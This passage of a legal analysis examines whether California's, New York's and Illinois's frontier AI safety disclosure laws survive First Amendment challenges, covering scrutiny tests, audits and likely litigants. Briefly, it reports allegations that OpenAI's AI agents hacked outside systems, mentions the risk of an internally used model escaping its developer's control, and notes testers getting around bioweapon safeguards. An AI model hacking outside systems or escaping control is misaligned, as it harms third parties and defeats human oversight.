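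Rules on cybersecurity and shutdown don't have this problem. They barely affect speech, and a duty to secure model weights should prevent more thefts than a duty to describe a company's security. The challenger's argument therefore works well against the required description. But a court is unlikely to apply strict scrutiny to that description, because it is a factual account of the company's own operations. The risk summaries are much more likely to face strict scrutiny, yet the argument is weakest against them because the most comparable direct rule is the release ban.

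#### Could a direct rule supply the information?

If California required every developer to install safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons, officials still wouldn't know how often a model had refused such requests in tests, or how testers had got around its safeguards. Similarly, investors can't learn from a limit on emissions how a company expects climate change to affect its business. That is presumably why the *Sanchez* majority named direct regulation as an alternative only for the aim of reducing emissions.

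California should therefore argue that producing information is one of SB 53's main aims. The statute's findings support this, since they show that the legislature wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and expected that smaller developers' models might need legislation later. Governments have measured and limited air pollution for decades, so a judge could reasonably expect California to know how to write an emissions rule. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI, so the state may need several years of reports before it can write a good conduct rule.

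That answer would move the dispute to other ways of getting the information. The legislature found that voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient, but its finding includes no company names or figures. A court applying strict scrutiny would want evidence, such as a list of developers that released models without reporting their tests.

The challenger could also propose confidential filing. Large developers already send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and they could send their other assessments the same way. California would then have to explain why the public needs to see the assessments. Its best explanation is that outside researchers have already found weaknesses in published safety frameworks that a small state office might have missed.

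### Alternatives under the easier tests

In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* that California's laws failed under any level of scrutiny and that the state had ignored less speech-restrictive ways to cut emissions. The majority accepted that kind of argument against the climate-risk reports but not against the reports of direct emissions, which it reviewed under intermediate scrutiny, according to WilmerHale.

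Courts still consider alternatives under intermediate scrutiny, especially when a state suppresses speech. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court applied the Central Hudson test to a federal ban on advertising particular compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients. Congress wanted to let pharmacists make these drugs without the usual federal approval, but feared that some would become large-scale manufacturers. The Court struck down the ban, five to four, partly because Congress could have restricted production directly, for example by forbidding commercial-scale equipment. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that regulating speech must be a last resort.

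An AI company would cite *Western States* if a court applied the Central Hudson test to SB 53. The comparison is imperfect because the federal ban in that case kept truthful information from patients and doctors, while SB 53 requires companies to disclose information. The Supreme Court also explained in 1989 that the Central Hudson test requires a rule to fit its aim reasonably, but not to be the least restrictive option.

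The argument has little force under the Zauderer test, which does not require the least restrictive means. The lack of conduct rules therefore poses the greatest risk to SB 53 if a court first decides that a document is not commercial speech.

### What a mostly disclosure law would lose

*Sanchez* also illustrates the third argument. SB 261 consists mainly of a duty to publish one kind of report, and the majority found the whole law likely unconstitutional. SB 253 requires companies to report several kinds of emissions, so California could keep enforcing part of it, at least until the district court decides whether the rest of the law can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. Similarly, in *NetChoice*, the appeals court in 2024 upheld the injunction against the risk assessment requirement but lifted it for many of the act's other rules.

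If SB 1047 had become law and a court had struck down its requirement to publish a safety protocol, the attorney general could still have enforced the shutdown, safeguard and release rules. If a court struck down SB 53's entire framework duty, California would be left with incident reports, whistleblower protections and basic facts about each model. No remaining part of the act would require a developer to take precautions against a catastrophe.

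This argument concerns how much a state would lose, not how likely it is to lose. A judge has no reason to find a reporting duty unconstitutional just because the statute contains few other duties. But the number of other duties may affect a company's decision to sue. A developer that defeated SB 1047's publication duty would still have faced the release ban, while one that defeated SB 53's framework duty would escape most of the act's burdens.

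### Can a state enforce a promise it required?

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to implement and comply with the frameworks they publish (DLA Piper, 2026). This is the main conduct duty left in the later laws. Because each company writes its own framework, a penalty for breaking it might look like a penalty for something the company said.

The closest Supreme Court precedent on enforcing promises is *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991). In 1982, Dan Cohen, who was working for the Republican candidate for Minnesota governor, offered reporters court records about the rival party's candidate for lieutenant governor. Reporters from two newspapers promised not to name Cohen. Their editors decided that his role was newsworthy and named him anyway, and his employer fired him that day. A jury awarded him damages, but Minnesota's highest court ruled that enforcing the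 promise would violate the newspapers' First Amendment rights.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. It reasoned that Minnesota's law on broken promises applied to everyone and did not single out the press, and that the newspapers had chosen their own obligations, so any limit on what they could print was "self-imposed." The ruling let a state enforce a promise even though doing so made the newspapers pay for publishing something true.

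*Cohen* helps California in one respect. Enforcing the newspapers' promise to stay silent directly affected what they could publish, whereas most promises in a safety framework concern conduct. If a company promises to keep its weights on an isolated network and then copies them to an ordinary server, the state can fine it for the copying without punishing any speech.

*Cohen* supports enforcing a framework once a company has written one, but it doesn't establish that the state may require the company to write it. The reporters could have refused Cohen's terms and done without his documents, but a large frontier developer can't refuse to write a framework. SB 53 also applies only to certain AI companies, unlike Minnesota's general rule about promises.

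#### Privacy policies and community standards

Privacy law offers a closer model. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy, and a site can violate the law by breaking its own policy. Such rules are common in consumer protection, which suggests that a court would not find it unusual for a state to make a company describe its practices and then hold it to that description.

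A similar rule was more controversial when it covered the moderation of speech. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to enforce their own published terms and community standards. In 2023, the district judge in the *NetChoice* case blocked that rule along with the rest of the act, reasoning that the state was trying to make companies exercise editorial judgment over content. The Ninth Circuit lifted that part of the injunction the following year without deciding whether the rule was valid. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in September Newsom signed a bill that repeals the act and replaces it with stricter requirements.

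Most of an AI safety framework is closer to a privacy policy than to community standards. A promise about server security, for example, doesn't involve editorial judgment. A promise that a model will refuse certain scientific questions is more sensitive, because the state would be enforcing a limit on what users can read. The company could still weaken that promise, so it would be better off than under a state list of forbidden answers.

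### Does the duty to comply rescue publication?

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety plans, which gives California a partial answer to the charge that the law only regulates speech. The duty to write a plan is closely tied to the duty to follow it, because nobody can enforce a plan that doesn't exist. Publishing the plan also lets employees, customers and researchers notice when a company breaks it.

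But California could enforce an unpublished plan if it required developers to file it with the attorney general. And if adding "comply with" were enough to turn a compelled statement into conduct, a state could evade the First Amendment in almost any disclosure law. For example, California could have required platforms to follow the hate speech definitions they reported under AB 587, which would have increased the burden on speech.

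The duty to comply helps the state more by changing what readers can learn from a framework. An unenforced safety policy may be little more than a statement of good intentions. Once the law makes a company follow its policy, a hospital that buys access to the company's model can treat the policy as a description of how the company will behave. The policy is then more like terms of service, which the Ninth Circuit has suggested may be commercial speech.

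This reasoning does not extend to the risk summaries. Unlike a promise to test a model, a prediction that the model probably won't cause a catastrophe gives the company nothing to comply with. If a court objects to compelled predictions, the duty to follow the framework won't justify requiring them.

### Do companies have a reason to promise less?

A developer could write either of these commitments:

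- It will not release a model that scores above 20% on a named biology test until an outside laboratory has confirmed that its safeguards work.
- It will consider appropriate safeguards when its tests indicate a heightened risk.

The first commitment gives the public useful information, and a court could easily treat it as a factual statement about the company's procedures. It also gives the attorney general a clear violation to prove if the company releases a model too early. The second is so vague that the company could hardly break it. The duty to comply therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the specific commitments that are most useful and easiest to defend as factual.

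Several things limit this incentive. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they define their danger thresholds, and New York requires a description "in detail," so a framework of only vague promises might violate both laws. Customers and employees may also expect more specific promises. The penalty is also small, since California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. A fine that size is unlikely to deter a company from making a promise it values, but it may not make the company keep the promise either.

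Companies can also change their promises. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. A developer could apparently loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model under the new threshold on March 2, and publish the change on March 31. The attorney general could argue that the developer had to follow the published framework until it posted a new one, but the statute doesn't clearly settle the point.

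There is little evidence yet of how companies have responded. Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from the voluntary policy in which it recommends safety practices for the whole industry. It may be wary of making its ambitions enforceable, but keeping the documents separate is also a sensible way to distinguish its procedures from its views on public policy. A better test would compare successive versions of several companies' frameworks to see whether firm commitments became vaguer after enforcement began.

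If the laws did lead companies to promise less, a challenger could cite that against the laws too, because a rule that replaced detailed voluntary policies with cautious legal documents would be hard to justify under the Central Hudson test.

### The four possible designs

These laws combine conduct and disclosure duties in different ways. The table places each one according to its main safety duties.

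| Design | Laws | Who checks compliance | Defense of the disclosure duties | What remains if publication falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct only | None of the frontier AI laws | Officials | None needed, though a release ban could still face a speech claim | All of the safety rules |
| Conduct plus disclosure | SB 1047 (vetoed); RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 1047: an outside auditor and the attorney general; RAISE: officials | Some reports help enforce conduct rules; public documents need a separate defense | Safeguards and the release ban; in SB 1047, also shutdown, security and audits |
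| Disclosure plus a duty to comply | SB 53; amended RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | California and New York: officials; Illinois: an outside auditor and the attorney general | Mostly commercial speech, with some help from the duty to comply | At best, a duty to follow an unpublished plan, along with incident reports |
| Disclosure only | No frontier AI law; examples elsewhere are AB 2013, SB 253 and SB 261 | Officials | Commercial speech | Little or nothing, unless some of the disclosures survive |

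A law with only conduct duties would avoid compelled speech, but the public would have no way to learn what developers had found. Whether it could survive a First Amendment challenge would depend on which conduct it regulated, since a security rule is much easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights.

Illinois has brought back one feature of SB 1047, the outside auditor, but its auditors check companies against standards that the companies largely write themselves.

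### Illinois requires audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act otherwise closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's and New York's laws.

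Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties take effect later, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. Maximum penalties are the same as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Akerman described the audit process before Pritzker signed the bill. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety and must share no financial interest with the developer. It can see unredacted versions of published documents and anything else it reasonably needs. In its report, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially met the act's requirements, points out any significant departures and recommends changes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and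 a redacted copy of the report, and must send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Suppose a developer promises to have an outside laboratory test its safeguards before each release, but releases a model two weeks before the laboratory finishes. In California, officials might learn of this only if an employee reported it. In Illinois, the auditor should find the discrepancy in the company's records, and the public would read about it in the auditor's report.

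#### Do audits help or hurt a free speech defense?

The duties to hire an auditor and give it access to records are conduct duties, which a court would probably uphold as ordinary business regulation. They also help the state justify requiring a framework, because the auditor needs a document to check the company against. An auditor's finding that a company missed one of its own deadlines is a fact about the company's operations, like an emissions figure.

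The duty to publish the auditor's report is more open to challenge. A developer would have to post another organization's criticism on its own website, including recommendations the developer might reject. The developer could cite the Supreme Court's ruling on the utility newsletter. Illinois could answer that the report concerns the developer's own compliance. Public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions on their accounts.

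That comparison depends on whether auditors have reliable standards. Accountants work from detailed rules about revenue and debt, but Akerman found no broadly recognized certification standards for AI safety audits. TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it would require "highly subjective determinations." This complaint is weak if an auditor only checks whether the company followed its framework. It would be stronger if the auditor judged whether the safeguards were good enough, because reasonable experts could disagree and the company would still have to publish the auditor's opinion.

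Audits could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, because an auditor can check whether a company has met a precise commitment, and the company must publish the result. But an auditor can point out in its recommendations that a commitment is too vague to check, which could embarrass a company that promises very little.

Illinois may let a developer follow federal rules instead of state rules if the state finds the two substantially equivalent. Akerman notes that the federal rules would also have to require independent audits, so the legislature evidently considered outside checks essential to the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

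### California makes audits optional

California took a smaller step on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system to recognize independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition by January 1, 2028. The bill's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows developers to operate without hiring one of these organizations or undergoing an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system "voluntary."

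The companion bill regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. They must meet independence standards and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. An auditor might challenge the registration rule on free speech grounds, because an audit report is an expert opinion. But states license many people who give expert opinions for money, including accountants.

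SB 813 offers developers a modest incentive to get audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, the fact that the company was audited under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The *Sanchez* majority thought California could have used this kind of encouragement to get climate-risk disclosures. A company challenging SB 53 could therefore cite SB 813 to argue that the state can encourage safety work without compelling anyone to speak.

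California can reply persuasively that SB 813 does not make the verification organizations publish what they find about any developer's models, although they must report on their own methods, funding and independence to the agency and the legislature. A voluntary audit might reduce danger at a company that chose to have one and still leave the public unable to compare that company with its rivals. Officials also can't learn anything from voluntary audits about a developer that declines to take part.

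California may eventually require the audits it now only encourages. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step toward future requirements. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that SB 1119, signed a day after those laws, already requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also sets conduct rules, including age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. If California added mandatory audits to SB 53 without new conduct rules, the auditors would have much less to enforce, because the main safety standards would still be the ones each developer had written for itself.

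## Who might sue, and would New York's law fare differently from California's?

No lawsuit against SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act had made the news by early December 2026. If someone sues, New York's law would probably do better in court than California's, even though both make large developers publish nearly the same documents. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a wide range of disclosures since 2001, and it has no ruling like the *Sanchez* decision against climate-risk reports. But it applies that test only to information about what a company offers, so the test may not cover the part of a safety framework that concerns models a developer uses only in-house.

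### Developers with and without a reason to sue

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and a developer that has waited this long to sue has weakened its case for a preliminary injunction. A judge may doubt that the company urgently needs one if its framework has been on its website for most of a year. The company would have the same problem in New York, where it would have to publish little beyond what it had already published for California, apart from whatever more the words "in detail" require.

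New York opened an online portal on November 10 and told large developers to register by January 1, 2027, when its law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). xAI sued over California's training data law shortly before it took effect, so a developer on the same timing would sue New York around the end of 2026.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. Companies like these have little to gain from a lawsuit, because they published safety policies before any state required it and the laws make their rivals do the same. A company that sued would also have to tell customers and employees that it objects to describing its own precautions. If the case went past the early stages, the company might have to hand over internal documents about how it assesses danger, which could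 be more embarrassing than the safety framework the law requires it to publish.

A developer that supports a law can still raise a First Amendment defense when the state tries to punish it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents hacked outside systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

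A speech defense to the allegation about safeguards would be weak because that allegation concerns conduct. The allegation that OpenAI misled people concerns its statements, and OpenAI could argue that some of them were opinions about risk rather than claims made to sell a product. A developer could make the same argument under SB 53's false-statement ban. If California sought a penalty because a company broke its own framework, the company could argue that the state had no right to demand the framework. The court would then be judging one document and one alleged violation, which is simpler than judging a whole law on its face, but the company would be making its argument while accused of endangering people.

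xAI is the developer most likely to sue first. Within about four months it challenged California's training data law and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and its sister company X challenged content moderation reports in both California and New York. xAI's weak point is that it had already published its own numerical risk thresholds before SB 53 took effect, so it would struggle to portray a description of thresholds as an opinion that the state forced out of it. It would do better to attack the summaries of risk assessments.

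### Trade associations

An association can usually sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone and the issue relates to the group's purpose. A developer can therefore benefit from a lawsuit without being a named plaintiff. Suing through an association became more useful after *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not extend an injunction beyond what the plaintiffs need. If xAI won an injunction alone, other developers would still have to comply with the law, but an injunction for an association could protect all of its affected members.

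In November 2026, NetChoice, which sues often, challenged a New York law that makes social media platforms display warning labels about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). NetChoice argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing users to view warnings about harm to mental health. Those warnings are easier to challenge than a safety framework because the platform has to deliver a message about its own harmfulness, while a developer writes its own framework and may say that a risk is small.

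Two things may discourage an association from challenging the frontier AI laws. First, only a handful of companies both train frontier models and have over $500 million in revenue. The association would need a member among them that wanted the suit, and other members might support the law. Second, the association would probably bring a facial challenge, because an as-applied claim depends on details that each company would have to supply. After *Moody*, a facial challenge would require it to show how the duties affect every kind of developer and document they cover.

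### The executive order and the Commerce Department's review

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Commerce Department to review state AI laws and publish a list of "onerous" ones. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* says the reviewers had to look for, among other things, laws that make AI systems alter or suppress their outputs and laws whose disclosure duties raise constitutional concerns. A letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans notes that the president specifically asked whether the laws were consistent with the First Amendment. The order was therefore aimed at disclosure duties, on which SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly rely, but it named neither law. Colorado's was the only state AI law it singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

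Commerce's list was due on March 11, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in late June that Commerce still had not published it, so online accounts of a March list that names SB 53 are doubtful. The order also directed Commerce to restrict broadband funding for states with laws on the list, and S&P Global Market Intelligence estimates that billions of dollars are at stake. The threat of losing that money could persuade a legislature to repeal a disclosure duty that a court would have upheld.

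Some members of Congress wanted the RAISE Act on the list. *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) says that the two Republicans, from Colorado and New York, raised concerns about their own states' laws with Commerce on February 19. They wrote five weeks before Governor Hochul signed the amendment, when the RAISE Act still banned dangerous releases, so their letter is weak evidence of how the administration would view the current text.

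### What the federal government could argue in court

The order also called for an AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department set up on January 9, 2026. The task force's job is to challenge state AI laws that burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are "otherwise unlawful."

The Justice Department's most prominent step so far was to join xAI's suit against Colorado on April 24. Its task force may not have been behind the move, since Jenner & Block points out that the department's press statement never mentioned the task force. The department relied on equal protection and left the speech claim to xAI.

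That choice illustrates a difficulty for any federal suit against SB 53. The First Amendment protects private speakers from government, so California doesn't violate any free speech right of the United States by making a company publish a safety plan. A federal civil rights statute lets the U.S. attorney general intervene in equal protection cases of general public importance, but no comparable statute covers free speech claims. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the Third Circuit refused to let the Justice Department sue a city over police abuse of its residents' constitutional rights, because Congress had not authorized such suits. Courts in California and New York don't have to follow that decision, but they would probably ask what gave the department the right to sue.

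If the department sued on its own, it would have to assert a federal interest instead. It could argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, most of which comes from farms in other states. The department could also argue that federal law overrides the state laws, but it would need a federal law to cite, because an executive order can't displace a state statute by itself.

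Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The proposal would also require large developers to take steps to address catastrophic risks and to disclose those risks. If it passed, a company that objected to compelled speech could make much the same claim against the federal government as it could against a state.

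The department's easiest option is to file a brief supporting a company's First Amendment claim, since the department would not need a claim of its own. Judges would take the brief seriously, but a developer or trade association would have to sue first.

### How the Second Circuit reads *Zauderer*

The Second Circuit adopted the broad view of the Zauderer test early. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont rule that made manufacturers label lamps containing mercury and explain how to dispose of them. Vermont's main purpose was to protect health and the environment, not to prevent deception. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the court let the city require some restaurants to put calorie counts on their menus. In both cases, it asked only whether the rule was reasonably related to its purpose.

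In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), the court extended the test to disclosures made to employees rather than customers. New York had required employers to mention the state's workplace antidiscrimination protections in their handbooks, and the court treated the notice as information about the terms of employment. That ruling helps New York answer the objection that safety documents aren't addressed to buyers.

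In August, the Second Circuit set out the limits of this line of cases in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026). A city law required food delivery platforms to give restaurants the name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order of every customer who ordered from them, unless the customer opted out. The city argued that the platforms sold access to customers, so the data described their service. The court rejected this argument because the Zauderer test covers only disclosures about a speaker's own goods or services, and the required data described the people who used the platforms. It relied on *Safelite Group, Inc. v. Jepsen* (2014), where it had refused to apply the test to a Connecticut rule that made insurance claims administrators name a competitor whenever they recommended their own auto-glass shop.

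The judges also gave examples of information that would be about a platform's service, including its commissions, how it ranks restaurants, and its grounds for closing an account. A developer's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release are much closer to those examples than to a list of customers' phone numbers.

The city also lost under the Central Hudson test, because it had offered no evidence that an obvious alternative would fail. That alternative was sharing data only about customers who opted in, as one platform already did under some agreements. The city objected that any alternative would give restaurants less data. The court answered that the data was the compelled speech, so any lighter burden would mean less of it. If a court applied this test to the RAISE Act, New York would face the same answer if it argued that anything short of publication would tell the public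 less.

### The pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires retailers to tell customers, in capital letters, when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation challenged it as compelled speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025 (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). He found that the notice reasonably served the state's interest in helping consumers understand how stores set prices.

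The retailers appealed. The National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that the state has no deception to prevent and that the notice is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) calls the notice "large and ominous" and says New York failed to show that the ads harm the public. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), filed in February, defends the ruling. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

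The result will matter to AI developers either way. If the Second Circuit upholds the notice, it will probably confirm that a true statement about a company's own practice doesn't become controversial because it makes customers uneasy. If it sides with the retailers because New York lacked evidence of harm, the state will have more to prove about AI catastrophes, which have not happened yet. A loss would hurt the state less if the court objected only that the state wrote the notice and made it sound alarming, because the RAISE Act doesn't give developers any text to repeat.

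### Content moderation reports

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act closely resembles California's AB 587. It requires social media companies to report to the state on how they moderate hate speech and other contested categories of content. X sued, arguing that it would face lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech," according to Stempel (2026). Judge John Cronan of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected the argument in August 2026. He treated the reports as factual and uncontroversial information about X's own policies and found them reasonably related to the state's interest.

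The Ninth Circuit had held the opposite about California's reports two years earlier. Both courts could agree that X has its own policy on hate speech. But Cronan treated the report as a factual statement about that policy, whereas the Ninth Circuit thought that describing the policy revealed an opinion about which speech deserves protection.

Cronan's approach would make the RAISE Act easy to defend. If a company's definition of hate speech is a fact about its service, then so is its threshold for a dangerous biology score, and biology is a much less political subject than hate speech. But the Ninth Circuit reversed a California judge who had reasoned similarly. Cronan's ruling also doesn't bind other judges in New York, and the Second Circuit could disagree with it if X appealed.

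In *RealPage, Inc. v. James*, Manhattan judge Valerie Caproni blocked part of a New York law in September 2026 that stopped landlords from setting rents based on certain software's recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. She found that the rule probably failed intermediate scrutiny, but called it a "close call." Because the ruling concerns a restriction on speech rather than a duty to disclose, it would matter most if New York penalized a developer for breaking a promise that its model would refuse certain requests. The developer could then argue that the state was restricting the model's answers.

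### The framework duty in New York

Most of a frontier AI framework should qualify for the Zauderer test in the Second Circuit. A developer's rules on testing, safeguards and security describe the models it sells, and a hospital or bank can use that information to choose between products. The *DoorDash* judges said the purpose of lenient review was to help buyers in this way, and the customer data in that case did not serve that purpose because it gave restaurants no information about the platform.

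The section on internal use fits the lenient test less well. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will escape its control. The company may never sell that model, so a challenger could argue that information about it isn't about goods or services the company offers, and that *DoorDash* therefore rules out the lenient test. New York could answer that developers often use a model internally before they release it, so customers have an interest in how it behaved. That answer works for a model about to go on sale, but not for one the company intends to keep for its own research.

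If a court applied the Central Hudson test to this section instead, the challenger could propose confidential filing, which the RAISE Act already lets the new office consider. New York would need evidence that publication achieves more than confidential filing would, though the *DoorDash* opinion acknowledged that governments have considerable leeway under this test.

The summaries of risk assessments are also less vulnerable in New York than in California, though a court could still strike them down. A New York judge could follow Cronan and treat a summary as a factual report of what the company concluded, but could also be persuaded by the reasoning about forecasts in *Sanchez*, which isn't binding there.

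### The disclosure statement

The statement that large developers file with the Department of Financial Services is the document required by the RAISE Act that is safest from a First Amendment challenge. It identifies the company's main owners and contact people, as many business registrations do. A challenger could cite *DoorDash* to argue that owners are third parties, not goods or services. Even if that argument took the statement outside the Zauderer test, New York would have little trouble defending the requirement under the Central Hudson test, because a regulator needs to know who controls a company and whom to call in an emergency.

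The stronger objection is to the rule that a developer may not operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed. If a model counts as speech, this rule looks like a license to publish. But the encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed mainly because officials could refuse permission for almost any reason. Under the RAISE Act, a developer's right to operate doesn't depend on an official's opinion of its model, so a court would probably see the filing as ordinary registration. The objection would carry more weight if the department started using the filing process to delay companies it considered unsafe.

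### Could the same duty stand in one state and fall in the other?

New York's law could fare differently from California's because federal appeals courts don't have to follow one another. The two states' content moderation laws have already fared differently, at least until the Second Circuit reviews Cronan's ruling. The table compares the likely outcomes for the AI laws.

| Duty | New York | California |
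|---|---|---|
| Describing security, governance and incident response | Very likely to stand | Likely to stand |
| Describing risk thresholds | Likely to stand | Likely to stand, with more doubt |
| Describing the approach to internal use | Likely to stand, perhaps under a harder test | Likely to stand, with more doubt |
| Publishing summaries of risk assessments | More likely to stand than fall | Could go either way |
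| Filing a disclosure statement | Very likely to stand | No such duty |

A company can't easily avoid an unfavorable court by suing elsewhere, because a suit to stop a state's attorney general from enforcing a law usually has to be filed in a federal court in that state. Even within California, state and federal courts could reach different results, because the state courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the First Amendment. If the attorney general sought a penalty in state court, a developer could lose on an argument that had succeeded in a federal case.

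Winning in California alone would also do little for a large developer that operates in both states. If a court stopped California from requiring risk summaries but New York kept its nearly identical duty, the developer would still have to post the summary on its website, where Californians could read it too. To escape the duty, it would have to win in New York as well, and probably in Illinois, which is in a third federal circuit. A challenger that wants to avoid disclosing its opinions therefore needs a Supreme Court ruling, and conflicting decisions in two circuits would be one of the best ways to get one.

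### What the Supreme Court would have to settle

The Supreme Court would probably first consider whether the *Zauderer* test applies when a state isn't trying to prevent deception. The Second Circuit decided in 2001 that it does. If the justices disagreed, New York would lose most of its advantage over California, and both states would have to defend their laws under the *Central Hudson* test or strict scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote *NIFLA*, said in 2010 that he would be willing to reconsider *Zauderer* itself.

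The Supreme Court could also adopt a compromise. In the Second Circuit's *DoorDash* case, Judge Park wrote separately that helping restaurants compete with platforms was not a good enough reason to compel speech. He quoted an opinion that Brett Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals court judge in 2014. Kavanaugh looked to history and tradition to decide which government interests could justify compelled commercial disclosures, and he named preventing deception and protecting health or safety. If the Court adopted that view, states would have a good argument that their AI laws serve a traditional safety interest by helping to prevent mass casualties. They would not have that argument for a law that made developers report on political bias in their models.

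The Court would also have to decide whether a company's description of its own policy on a disputed subject is fact or opinion. If it is fact, both states' framework requirements should survive, along with New York's content moderation reports. If it is opinion, states would find it hard to require any company to explain how it handles a controversial risk, even one that its own product creates. The justices could avoid both results by distinguishing the description of a policy from a forecast about a particular model. They would then uphold most of the framework requirements and apply a stricter test to the risk summaries.
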